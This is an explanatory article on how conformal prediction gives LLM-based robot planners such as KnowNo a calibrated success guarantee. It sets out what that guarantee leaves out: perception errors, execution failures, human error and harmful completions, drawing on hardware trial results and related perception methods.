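# What a robot planner's uncertainty guarantee leaves out: errors in perception, execution and the model of the world

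## How a robot planner with calibrated uncertainty works

A robot planner is the part of a robot's software that chooses what the robot does next. Many research robots now use a large language model as the planner. This is a neural network trained to predict text, and it can turn an everyday instruction into steps such as "pick up the plastic bowl". Language models get some of these steps wrong, often with high confidence, so since 2023 roboticists have been adding a statistical layer that compares the model's confidence with its record on a few hundred held-out examples. The layer uses that record to determine when the robot may act alone and when it must ask a person.

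A planner adjusted in this way is called calibrated, and under certain conditions its stated error rate holds on new cases of the same kind. For instance, a user can require the robot to choose a correct action in at least 85% of tasks, including those in which it first asks for help. This percentage covers only the choice of action. It does not account for failures that occur because the cameras missed something, the gripper slipped or the robot's description of the world was wrong.

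### From the camera to the bowl

Suppose a household robot is at a kitchen counter with a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on it, and someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". Perception software identifies the objects in a camera image and lists them, often in a line of text such as "there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter". The planner uses that text and the instruction to choose a step, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". A skill, meaning a low-level routine such as "grasp" or "go to", turns the step into motor commands. The motors then move the arm, which may put the bowl in the microwave or drop it on the floor.

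Each link works only with the output of the link before it. The planner receives only the sentence about the counter, so if the perception software fails to detect the plastic bowl, the planner chooses among steps that involve the metal one.

The bowl example comes from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the calibrated language planner as KnowNo. The robots in the paper followed the same chain, but the components varied between set-ups. On the tabletop, off-the-shelf object detectors identified and located objects, and simple pick-and-place routines moved them. In an office kitchen, a neural network named RT-1 controlled the arm directly from camera images for most tasks. For some harder tasks, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers assumed the objects' positions were known and scripted the motion.

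### Conformal prediction

A language model might give "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" a confidence of 0.44, but that score alone doesn't show how likely the answer is to be right. One model may be right nearly every time it reports 0.44, and another may be right one time in ten. Conformal prediction measures how much confidence the model placed in the right answer on cases where that answer is already known. It uses those measurements to turn the model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

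The known cases form the calibration set. KnowNo's set had 400 scenarios drawn at random, each with a scene description, an instruction and a label for the correct step. Labelling them took about an hour and a half when the robot had one decision to make and about four hours when it had several.

Each calibration example then gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the model did on it. KnowNo's score is one minus the model's confidence in the correct answer, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1.

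Next comes the threshold. Let $N$ be the number of calibration examples and $\epsilon$ the error rate that the user will accept. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest score},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, the calculation is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. The threshold is the 341st smallest score.

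For a new case $x$, where nobody has told the robot the answer, the method keeps every option $y$ in which the model's confidence $\hat f(x)_y$ is high enough:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q \,\}.$$

This is the prediction set. Its coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the true answer, satisfies

$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1-\epsilon .$$

The guarantee comes from ranking the new case's score among the 400 calibration scores. That score exists, although nobody can compute it without the answer. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks. It is among the lowest 341 with probability 341/401, or 85.04%, and the true answer then passes the threshold. Using the 340th score would give 340/401, or 84.8%, just short of the requested 85%, which is why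 the formula uses $N+1$ rather than $N$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) also gives an upper limit, $1-\epsilon+1/(N+1)$, which holds after a small correction for ties. Here the limit is 85.25%, so the method delivers almost exactly the rate the user requested.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the prediction sets become less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the model's scores were random noise, the prediction set would be a random selection of options, large enough to include the right one often enough but useless for making a decision. Ren and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they swapped language models on the kitchen tasks, without running the robot. GPT-3.5 had a marked bias towards the options labelled D and E. KnowNo still met its 85% target with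 GPT-3.5, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a version of Google's PaLM 2.

### How KnowNo chooses or asks

Language models were planning for robots before KnowNo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) places SayCan, a 2022 system, at the start of this line of work. SayCan multiplies the language model's estimate of how relevant a skill is to the instruction by a learned estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed in the current physical state. KnowNo calibrates only the language model's side of that judgement. Ren and colleagues describe KnowNo as the first use of conformal prediction for planning in language.

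The software first gives the language model the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and prompts it to write four different next steps. The software then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It shows the model this list, asks for the letter of the correct option, and records the probability the model assigns to each letter. The conformal calculation uses these five probabilities as the model's confidence in each option.

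The planner uses a multiple-choice question so that the length of the options doesn't distort their scores. A model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive pieces of text, so a long sentence tends to score lower than a short one, regardless of merit. Scoring a single letter for each option avoids this. In a simulated task with vague numbers ("move a few blocks"), where the options differed most in length, a planner using conformal prediction on raw sentence probabilities kept 4.06 options on average and asked for help every time. With letters, it kept 2.17 and asked in 79% of cases.

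For the bowls, Ren and colleagues show these confidences:

| Possible next step | Confidence | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put plastic bowl in microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| Put metal bowl in microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put plastic bowl in recycling bin | 0.08 | No |
| Put metal bowl in landfill bin | 0.03 | No |

The confidence threshold in this example is 0.21, which corresponds to a nonconformity threshold $\hat q$ of 0.79. Two steps clear the confidence threshold, so the set contains both and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" The person answers that they mean plastic, and the robot goes ahead. If only one step had cleared the threshold, the robot would have carried it out without asking.

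The threshold therefore controls how often the robot asks for help. At 0.42, only the plastic bowl would remain on the list, and the robot would act at once. It would happen to be right, but the safe bowl scores only 0.03 higher than one that could start a fire. At 0.05, the list would also include the recycling bin, a silly option that the person would have to read. If a user demands a lower error rate, the threshold falls, so the sets grow and the robot asks more often.

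Coverage translates into a rate of correct choices because a set that contains the correct step leads to the correct choice. If the correct step is the only one in the set, the robot takes it. If the set contains others, the person picks it out. If the correct entry is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing step. Conformal prediction limits the remaining cases, in which the set lacks the correct step, to a share $\epsilon$, here 15%. If such a set offers several wrong steps, the person can see that none of them will do and stop the robot. If it contains a single wrong step, the robot carries it out without asking.

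Some instructions have more than one right answer. If a person asks for a soda and both a Coke and a Sprite are on the counter, either will do, and asking which one would be a nuisance. For such tasks, KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option that the model rates highest, so the set contains at least that one. When told "bring me a fruit" with an apple and an orange available, it kept only the apple in the set and fetched it.

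The user also wants as few questions as possible, but the theory offers a weaker guarantee here. Prediction sets built this way reach their coverage even if the model's confidences don't match the true probabilities, but they have the smallest average size of any sets with that coverage only if the confidences do match.

### Plans with several steps

Putting a bowl in a microwave may take three decisions: open the door, put the right bowl in, and close the door. Calibrating each decision separately at 85% would not give 85% for the whole task. If the errors were independent, all three sets would contain the right step in only 0.85³, or 61%, of runs. One could split the 15% error allowance into 5% per step, but Ren and colleagues judged this approach too conservative in earlier robotics work. A deeper difficulty is that the steps of one task are not exchangeable with one another, because what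 the robot meets at the second step depends on what it did at the first.

KnowNo's answer is to treat a whole task as a single calibration example. Each of the 400 examples becomes a sequence of scenes with the correct step for each, recorded with the correct steps taken all along the way. Its score comes from the worst moment in the sequence:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \min_{t}\ \hat f(x^t)_{y^t},$$

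where $x^t$ is the scene at step $t$ and $y^t$ the correct step there. Suppose the model gives the correct option 0.93 for opening the door, 0.44 for the bowl and 0.88 for closing the door. The sequence counts as 0.44, and its nonconformity score is 0.56. The threshold then comes from the 400 sequence scores by the same rule as before.

A robot in the middle of a task can't yet compute the lowest confidence in the whole sequence, but it can apply the same threshold at each step. The two tests are equivalent because the lowest confidence meets the threshold exactly when every confidence does. The sets the robot builds step by step therefore contain the entire correct plan in at least $1-\epsilon$ of tasks.

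The dependence between steps is harmless here. As long as each set contains the correct step, either the robot takes that step or the person selects it, so the next scene is one that could have occurred in a calibration sequence. Once a set misses the correct step, the robot may well enter scenes unlike any in the calibration set, but the task already counts as a failure, so later mistakes can't raise the failure count.

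This method can make the robot ask more questions, especially when the plan is long. The minimum confidence over ten steps is usually lower than the minimum over three, so long tasks lower the confidence threshold. That threshold applies at every step, including the easy ones, so one habitually difficult decision can lead to more questions throughout the task.

### The average calibration set and the one in hand

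The 85% above is an average over both the new tasks the robot meets and the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Engineers would see that rate if they drew a fresh set of 400 examples before every task, but in practice they collect one set and keep it. If that set happens to contain unusually easy examples, the threshold is too strict, and the robot falls short of 85% for as long as the set stays in use.

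How far short has an exact answer. For a fixed calibration set, the coverage over endless new cases is itself a random quantity, and (leaving ties aside) it follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(N+1-v,\ v), \qquad v = \lfloor (N+1)\epsilon \rfloor ,$$

with the last brackets rounding down. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, brought this result to the kind of conformal prediction that uses a separate calibration set, and traced the same curve back to work on statistical tolerance regions in the 1940s. For 400 examples and a 15% error rate, $v$ is 60. The average coverage is 85.04%, as before, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. One calibration set in a hundred would give a robot whose true coverage is about 81% or less.

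To guard against an unlucky calibration set, KnowNo calibrates at an error rate $\hat\epsilon$ smaller than the one the user requested. It chooses $\hat\epsilon$ so that 99% of possible calibration sets give at least the requested coverage. In the example of 400 cases and 85% coverage, the Beta formula gives an $\hat\epsilon$ of about 11%, which moves the threshold from the 341st smallest score to the 357th. The higher threshold keeps more options, so the robot asks for help more often. The user can then be 99% confident that the particular calibration set the robot uses gives at least 85% coverage on new tasks.

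A larger calibration set narrows the gap between actual and target coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes, because coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

### Planners built on KnowNo

Later work has largely kept the conformal step and changed the steps around it, mostly to reduce needless questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) improves the language model's confidences before calibration. The system stores several hundred past tasks. For each one, the model was shown the answers and wrote an explanation of why certain options were right. Given a new instruction, the system retrieves the three most similar entries, has the model reason in the same way, and then asks it for the letter of an option. Better reasoning concentrates the nonconformity scores near zero, which makes the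 prediction sets smaller.

Their paper also argues, fairly, that a help rate can make a planner look better than it is. If the request is for a soda and the prediction set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the set counts as a success even though the robot is about to ask a foolish question. They therefore count separately how often a robot asks when the task is clear ("overasking") and how often it is certain but wrong ("overstepping").

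*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) changes the model itself through additional training, which repeatedly recomputes the conformal threshold and penalises the model whenever a wrong option clears it alongside the right one. The method was tested in a simulated grid world with six possible actions and a 95% target. Before this training, a small language model kept all six actions at every step and so asked for help every time. Ordinary training reduced the help rate to 12.7%, and training with the penalty reduced it to 9.7%. Coverage was 98.7% with either kind of training.

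If a planner treats five robots with ten possible actions each as a single robot, it has to choose among 100,000 joint moves. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner that avoids this by having the robots choose in turn. Each robot has its own prediction set and a prompt that includes the earlier choices. The success rate still applies to the plan for the whole team, and a person can see at once which robot is stuck.

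Two systems from 2026 use the prediction set differently. *CovNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction to switch between a quick answer from the language model and slower deliberation as a robot searches a building for an object. In KnowNo, a language model writes the options, which may describe actions the arm can't perform. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) instead uses options that describe the predicted results of motions proposed by the robot's own control policy, plus a "none of the above" option. If one motion is left in the set, the robot performs it, and if several are left, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" is left, the robot asks the person to correct its movements, and the corrections are used to train the control policy.

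## What the guarantee promises and what it assumes

A calibrated planner guarantees that its prediction set contains the correct step at least as often as the user asked, over new scenarios drawn in the same way as the calibration scenarios. For tasks with several steps, the rate is the share of tasks in which every set contains the correct step. A scenario includes the robot's surroundings, the instruction and the goal the person has in mind, so if two people say "put the Coke in the drawer" but mean different drawers, those are two scenarios.

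Ren and colleagues state their result more broadly, as a lower limit on the "task completion rate". But a correct step in the set leads to a completed task only under further conditions, which conformal prediction does not guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks, so a robot that asked about every step would satisfy it. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) warns that a robot tuned only for its error rate may overburden the person, and adds a second statistical bound, on how often the robot asks.

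### The conditions

Four things have to be true before the chosen rate applies to completed tasks:

- The text given to the language model describes the relevant objects correctly.
- The robot succeeds in carrying out whatever action it has chosen.
- The person answers every question correctly, and stops the robot if none of the options will do.
- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios.

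Conformal prediction itself requires only the condition about the distribution. The other conditions connect the prediction set to the physical outcome. Ren and colleagues name reliance on correct descriptions and successful actions as the primary limitation of their work, and reliance on faithful human help as another.

Because of how the calibration examples are generated, calibration does not detect errors in perception or movement. For the simulated tests, a short program chose an environment, a goal and an instruction at random from lists, without using a camera or a robot arm. The nonconformity score then compares the language model's confidence with the label, so a missed object or a slipping gripper does not affect the threshold.

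The algorithm in Ren and colleagues' conference paper assumes that the person asked for help always supplies the correct label. When a task has several steps and more than one acceptable way of doing them, a correct answer may not be enough, because the proof requires the person to pick the acceptable option that the language model rated highest. The software therefore lists the options in order of the model's confidence and asks the person to take the first acceptable one.

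Later planners have kept these conditions. S-ATLAS, the multi-robot planner by Wang and colleagues, assumes that skills are error-free, that the robots know every object's location and label in advance, and that nothing moves. The researchers state in their theorem that the success rate holds if the robots execute the plan without error. They used the same definition of success in their tests, comparing each plan with the correct one in a household simulator. The plans matched in 94.6% of cases for a target of 90%, and in 96.6% for a target of 95%. They call these figures "mission success rates", although the figures measure plans. CoFineLLM, the 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, draws its calibration scenarios in the same way and refers to the KnowNo paper for the proof.

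The planner in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) relaxes the condition on descriptions. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, assigns a probability to each fact about the scene. The planner collects the states of the scene that are likely enough and looks for a plan that works from all of them. If the true state is among them, the plan is valid, but only "under the symbolic model", meaning the planner's description of what each action does. The guarantee still doesn't cover execution errors, such as the gripper dropping the bowl.

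### KnowNo on real robots

The KnowNo paper includes two hardware tests that measured correct plans and completed tasks separately. In each trial of the tabletop test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items onto two plates for an imaginary person who likes eggs and fruit and dislikes doughnuts and sweets. The prompt included only some of the person's preferences, so the robot had to ask about the rest, and it asked at least once in 92% of trials. In the kitchen test, an arm on a mobile base picked up objects from a counter and sometimes put them in a drawer or a bin.

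| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Completed, given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop sorting | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Office kitchen | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The last column is completed tasks divided by correct plans, assuming no task succeeded after a wrong plan. For the kitchen this gives 0.76 / 0.87, or about 0.87. When the user asked for 85%, the robot chose correctly in 87% of trials and finished the job in 76%. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that chosen actions succeed, a condition the kitchen robot didn't meet.

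These rates don't show why a task failed after a correct plan. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues put the success rate of the kitchen robot's low-level actions at about 86% and attribute the gap between correct plans and completed tasks to failures in those actions. This narrows the cause only a little, because in most kitchen tasks the RT-1 network handled both seeing and moving. A failed action could mean that the network got the can's position wrong or that the gripper lost its hold.

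In 50 tabletop trials, the planner produced 38 correct plans and the arm completed 37 of them, failing once at a pick-and-place. One failure in 38 is too little evidence to judge the arm's reliability, because at the 95% confidence level the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, about the same as in the kitchen. The 50 trials are also a weak check on the planner, because chance alone could move its 76% success rate by about 12 points either way. Confidence in the 75% target therefore has to come from the theory and its conditions.

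The researchers also arranged the tabletop to suit the robot. The object detector often confused dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so they kept such pairs out of the same scene. They put clear tape on the doughnut and the waffle to give the suction gripper a smooth surface. These choices are reasonable in a test of a planner, but they mean the 97% applies to an arm working with selected and prepared objects.

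Human error would lower these figures further. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials. If the person had answered one question in twenty wrongly, even the success rate of the plans could have fallen by up to three points, from 87% to about 84%, which is below the 85% target.

### Completed tasks that do harm

A task completion rate can't be used as a safety rate, even if every condition above holds. A robot can deliver a sponge to the bin but strike and injure someone's hand on the way, or drop the sponge and fail the task without hurting anyone.

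*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unsafe success" for a run that reaches the goal but does damage along the way. In its example, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. The robot lifts the can, the bottle falls, and an ordinary checker records a success because the can ends up on the plate. Across 97 simulated tasks, the paper scores each run separately on whether it reaches the goal and whether it breaks a safety condition.

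A safety rate can also mislead. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another set of robot safety tests, tracks runs in which the robot never touches a task object. These runs count as safe, so a robot that did nothing would have a perfect safety record.

Robots that complete most of their tasks can still break safety rules often. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot motion. Fifteen of the models completed more than 90% of a set of tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke a safety rule. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke one. The rules are strict, and pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres can count as a violation, so many of these runs would have hurt nobody. The simulated scenes also contained no people, and the models had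 no calibrated planner above them, so the figures don't measure how often a robot like KnowNo's would cause harm.

Planning models show a similar gap. When OpenAI's GPT-4o planned household tasks in *IS-Bench* (2025), it completed 81.3% of them but only 33.8% safely. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), 41% of runs with the newer GPT-5 as planner succeeded but were unsafe. *IS-Bench* attributes the unsafe behaviour mainly to models failing to recognise risks, because the more capable models complied well when told exactly which hazards to deal with.

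Calibration depends on what the people who label the examples count as correct. If they mark the metal bowl as wrong for the microwave, the 85% reflects that hazard. If nobody thinks of a hazard, the planner can meet its target and still fail to avoid that hazard every time it arises.

The error rate also counts every wrong step once, however bad the result. Choosing the wrong drawer counts as much toward the 15% error limit as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Fan and colleagues met the same problem with contact forces. Under a limit of 200 newtons, contacts of 201 and 500 newtons both count as violations. They therefore added a severity score that rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit, so the 201-newton contact scores 0.005 and the 500-newton contact scores 1. KnowNo's guarantee has no such score, so its user can only choose a stricter error rate for the whole robot. Princeton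 University's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) gives the example of a surgical robot, which gets a much lower error tolerance than a robot that tidies a living room.

### Situations hidden in the average

A planner can also meet its overall success target while failing every task of one kind. The kitchen scenarios came in seven equally likely types. Some were plain requests for a drink, others didn't specify which drawer the person meant, and one type consisted of potentially unsafe instructions such as "place the bowl on the stove". A planner that got every potentially unsafe instruction wrong and everything else right would still succeed in six sevenths of the scenarios, or 85.7%, which is above the target.

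Nothing suggests that KnowNo behaved this way, and its extra margin for an unlucky calibration set makes such an extreme case less likely. But the stricter working rate of about 11% would still allow about three in four potentially unsafe instructions to fail.

The KnowNo paper contains a small example of how such a pattern could arise. A robot told to put the soda in the drawer kept only the top drawer in its prediction set and didn't ask which one the person meant. The person happened to mean the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. In their scenarios the person means the top drawer half the time and the middle one otherwise, so a planner that always chose the top drawer would be wrong in half of these cases, and every time for someone who keeps soda in the middle drawer.

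Engineers can calibrate each type of task separately, which gives each type its own threshold and its own guarantee. But each type then has fewer calibration examples. If 400 examples are split evenly among seven types, each type gets about 57, and the standard deviation of the coverage from one calibration set to another grows from 1.8 percentage points to about 4.5. Engineers also have to know the types beforehand and recognise which one a new task belongs to, so a hazard that nobody has listed is still covered only on average.

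### How many examples a small error rate needs

An error rate of 15% is far too high for any step that could injure someone, so a natural response is to ask for a much lower one. The threshold rule sets a limit on this, because position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ has to exist in a list of only $N$ calibration scores:

$$(N+1)(1-\epsilon) \le N \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

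Guaranteeing an error rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by leaving every option in the set, so the robot asks about everything.

These minimums guarantee the target coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), conformal failure detectors met their target on average, but many individual detectors missed it. Being 99% sure that a particular calibration set gives the target coverage requires more examples. Suppose the threshold is the highest of the $N$ scores, the most cautious choice. Coverage then falls short only if all $N$ scores land in the lower $1-\epsilon$ of the distribution, which happens with probability $(1-\epsilon)^N$. The last column of the table lists the smallest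 $N$ that keeps this probability below 1%.

| Error rate | Fewest examples, on average over calibration sets | Fewest examples to be 99% sure of one set |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | About 4.6 million |

KnowNo's 400 examples could therefore support an error rate of about 0.25% on average, or 1.1% with 99% confidence in the particular set.

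At the pace of KnowNo's labelling, 999,999 single-step examples would take 3,750 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person, and the same number of multi-step examples would take 10,000 hours. A large company could afford that. Labelling them accurately would be harder, because at the minimum sample size the threshold is the worst score in the set. If the model gave the right answer high confidence and the labeller ticked another, that one example would push the confidence threshold close to zero, and the robot would ask about nearly everything.

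The examples must also represent the conditions in which the robot will work, and a larger sample doesn't ensure that. In *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*, Vahs, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the same minimum for a controller that deals with unknown physical properties, such as the length of the cable below a small drone. A computer draws the samples, which are possible values of these properties, from its current estimate, so nobody has to label them. But the researchers note that the guarantee holds only if the samples come from the true distribution, and that an estimate built from a limited number of values may not match it.

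### In defence of the guarantee

Ren and colleagues state the main limitation of their guarantee and propose, as future work, including the uncertainty of perception and low-level control in the calibration. They never offered the guarantee as a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. But their abstract uses the looser phrase "statistical guarantees on task completion", and Princeton University introduced the work by calling robots' requests for help key to making them safer. Someone who reads only these descriptions could easily think the 85% applies to the whole robot.

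KnowNo reduces planning errors with a few hundred labelled examples and no retraining, and it works with any language model that reports probabilities for its answers. When the kitchen robot always acted on its first choice, it planned correctly in 62% of trials and completed the task in 51%. With KnowNo those figures rose to 87% and 76%, but the robot asked a question in two trials out of three. Wrong plans fell from 38% of trials to 13%, while the share of trials that failed after a correct plan stayed at 11%.

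## Errors in perception

A language planner computes its confidence from a description of the scene. If the description is wrong, the planner can confidently choose a step that suits the description but not the actual scene. The prediction set doesn't show this error, because the calculation never compares the description with the scene itself.

If the detector misses the plastic bowl in the microwave example, the description becomes "there is a metal bowl on the counter", while the instruction is still to put "the bowl" in the microwave. When the description included both bowls, two steps cleared the threshold and the robot asked which bowl the person meant. Missing the plastic bowl removes that ambiguity and makes the planner more certain, so a single step may clear the threshold. The robot then microwaves the metal bowl without asking.

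### How the errors reach the plan

A wrong label can have the same effect. If the detector reports the metal bowl as plastic, the description given to the planner lists two plastic bowls, and either seems suitable. If the description contains no coordinates, as in the kitchen example, an error in position doesn't change the planner's confidences. The planner correctly chooses the plastic bowl, but the gripper closes beside it.

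Hidden objects cause trouble because many planners treat any fact missing from the description as false. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* gives the example of a robot that has to bring a bowl from a closed cabinet to the sink. A planner that relies on a single reading of the image keeps sending the robot towards the unseen bowl and never has it open the cabinet. In another example, a radio stands behind the robot's gripper, and the vision-language model misclassifies the robot as already holding the book it has to shelve, so the robot sets off for the shelf without the book.

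Lidar, which measures distance from reflected laser light, can miss glass because much of the light passes through it. The simulated navigation test in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) uses error rates from earlier studies. It assumes that lidar misses glass 18.8% of the time and that partial occlusion hides 57.5% of obstacles. A route planner that receives such data may find a short, apparently clear path through a glass wall.

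Heavy smoke on a road causes a similar problem if the perception system doesn't report it. A driving planner can slow down for smoke only if the smoke appears in its input, and calibrating the planner's choices would not add missing smoke to that input.

Engineers could calibrate a language planner on camera images instead of correct descriptions, so that the guarantee would cover perception errors. When the detector missed the bowl the person wanted, the correct answer would be "an option not listed here", and the planner would probably give that option very little confidence. If the share of such cases in the calibration set exceeded the error rate the guarantee allows, the threshold would fall so low that the robot would ask about almost everything. Several groups have therefore tried to measure and correct perception errors before they reach the planner.

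### A margin around every detected obstacle

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to a robot's perception system. In its experiments, a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to cross a room 8 metres square without hitting any chairs. A neural network, 3DETR, used data from the robot's depth camera to draw a three-dimensional box around each object it detected. These boxes were often too small or slightly out of place, so the researchers enlarged them all by the same margin. They chose the margin so that, in at least 85% of new rooms, the enlarged boxes would contain every chair in view.

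To find the margin, they built 400 simulated rooms, each with one to five chairs modelled on real furniture. They ran the detector in every room from a fixed set of 2,000 sampled positions. (A later version of the work used 400 positions.) Let $A_i$ be the space that the chairs in room $i$ really occupy, and $B_{s,i}$ the space inside the predicted boxes as seen from position $s$. The room's nonconformity score is the smallest margin $q$ that makes the boxes cover the chairs from every sampled position:

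$$U_i = \min\{\, q : A_i \subseteq B_{s,i} + \Delta_q \ \text{ for every } s \,\},$$

where $\Delta_q$ means moving each side of every box outwards by $q$. If a chair sticks out of its box by 10 centimetres from most positions but by 60 from one corner, the room's score is 60 centimetres. Chairs that are out of view from a position don't count towards the score there. The planner treats hidden space as unknown and keeps the robot out of it.

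KnowNo scores a task by its worst step, and this method scores a room by its worst viewpoint for a similar reason. Enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route and therefore what it sees, so an error rate measured along the old route may not hold on the new one. A margin that works from every sampled position doesn't depend on the route.

The threshold is calculated from the 400 room scores by the same rule as in KnowNo, including the allowance for an unlucky calibration set. For a 15% error rate, the threshold is the 357th smallest score. This gave a margin of 0.75 metres in the simulated tests and 0.73 metres on the real robot. With 0.73 metres added on each side, a chair half a metre wide becomes almost two metres wide on the robot's map.

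Dixit and colleagues also calibrated a baseline that averaged errors over viewpoints as well as rooms, and its margin on the real robot was only 0.02 metres. The detector was therefore accurate to within a few centimetres from most viewpoints, but in about one room in nine, at least one viewpoint needed a margin of roughly 0.73 metres or more.

### From covered chairs to a safe route

A margin of 0.73 metres would block many routes if the robot applied it to each view separately. The software therefore combines the views. If the enlarged boxes contain every chair in the first view and again in the second, the chairs must lie where the two sets of boxes overlap. Writing $O_t$ for the space that the robot treats as occupied after view $t$, and $\hat O_{t+1}$ for the space inside the enlarged boxes in the next view, the update is

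$$O_{t+1} = O_t \cap \hat O_{t+1}.$$

The occupied space shrinks and the known free space grows as the robot walks. In the simulated rooms, a few views were enough to open up a route.

The planner then keeps the robot inside the free space. It also rejects any movement that would lead to an unavoidable collision, for instance one that leaves the robot too little room to stop. If the free space really is free, the robot doesn't hit anything, which gives the safety result

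$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{misdetection}) \le \epsilon ,$$

where a misdetection means that some visible part of a chair lies outside the enlarged boxes from at least one sampled position. The probabilities refer to new rooms.

The bound on collisions is conservative, because a robot can misdetect a chair and still pass it without a collision. In one simulated comparison, changing a planner setting reduced the baseline's collisions from 14% to 2% of rooms, while its misdetections rose from 54% to 64%. But the update can only add free space, so if a single view wrongly marks a chair's location as free, later views can't mark it as occupied again.

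### The trials in 30 rooms

In simulation, the robot with the calibrated margin had no collisions in 100 new rooms. Dixit and colleagues then arranged real chairs in 30 layouts and ran each method once in every layout. A 2025 extended version by Mei, Dixit and colleagues added 15 layouts in which the robot walked at about 1.5 metres per second instead of 0.4.

| Test | Margin chosen by | Collisions |
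|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, 30 layouts | Worst viewpoint (0.73 m) | 10% |
| Normal speed, 30 layouts | Average over viewpoints (0.02 m) | 50% |
| Faster, 15 layouts | Worst viewpoint | 20% |
| Faster, 15 layouts | Average over viewpoints | 66.7% |

The larger margin clearly helped, but three collisions in 30 trials are consistent with a true collision rate anywhere from 2% to 27% (95% confidence interval), so the trials can't confirm that the robot meets the 15% limit. The evidence is weaker still at the higher speed, where the robot collided in three of 15 trials. That 20% rate is above the limit, although chance could easily explain the difference. At this speed, the robot with the larger margin reached its goal in only 53.3% of trials. In about a quarter of trials, it avoided the chairs but didn't reach the goal.

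Perception errors may not have caused all of the collisions at normal speed. The baseline misdetected a chair in all 30 trials, and Mei and colleagues report 93.3% fewer misdetections, which leaves two trials with a misdetection. Three trials ended in a collision, so at least one collision seems to have happened while the robot's map of free space was correct. The robot may have moved differently from the plan or misjudged its own position.

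The safety result assumes that the robot knows where it is and that obstacles stay still. The margin does not protect a person who steps into space the robot has already marked as free. The result also covers only the sampled viewpoints, because nobody can test every position in a room.

The theorem also requires new rooms to resemble the calibration rooms. The real rooms contained four to eight chairs and the simulated calibration rooms one to five, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to the hardware trials. The low collision rate suggests that the margin still works with some extra clutter, but the calibration provides no evidence that it would work with a glass table.

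### When the detector draws no box

Enlarging the boxes can't help if an object has no box. If the detector finds nothing at all from some viewpoint, no margin is large enough and the formula gives the room an infinite score. If the detector misses one chair but has drawn boxes around the others, the margin has to grow until one of those boxes reaches the missed chair, which might take two or three metres.

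The threshold is the 357th smallest of 400 scores, so the 43 highest can be arbitrarily large without changing it. The detector could completely miss a chair in 43 of the calibration rooms, and the margin would still be 0.73 metres. If it missed one in many more rooms, the margin would jump to several metres and the robot would hardly be able to move.

The guarantee remains true in both cases, because rooms with a completely missed chair can fall within the permitted 15%. In those rooms, though, the robot may treat the chair as free space, and the margin gives no protection. Mei and colleagues' system makes complete misses less likely by keeping the 15 most likely boxes in each view, three times the largest number of chairs in a calibration room. A low-confidence detection that another system might discard still counts as an obstacle.

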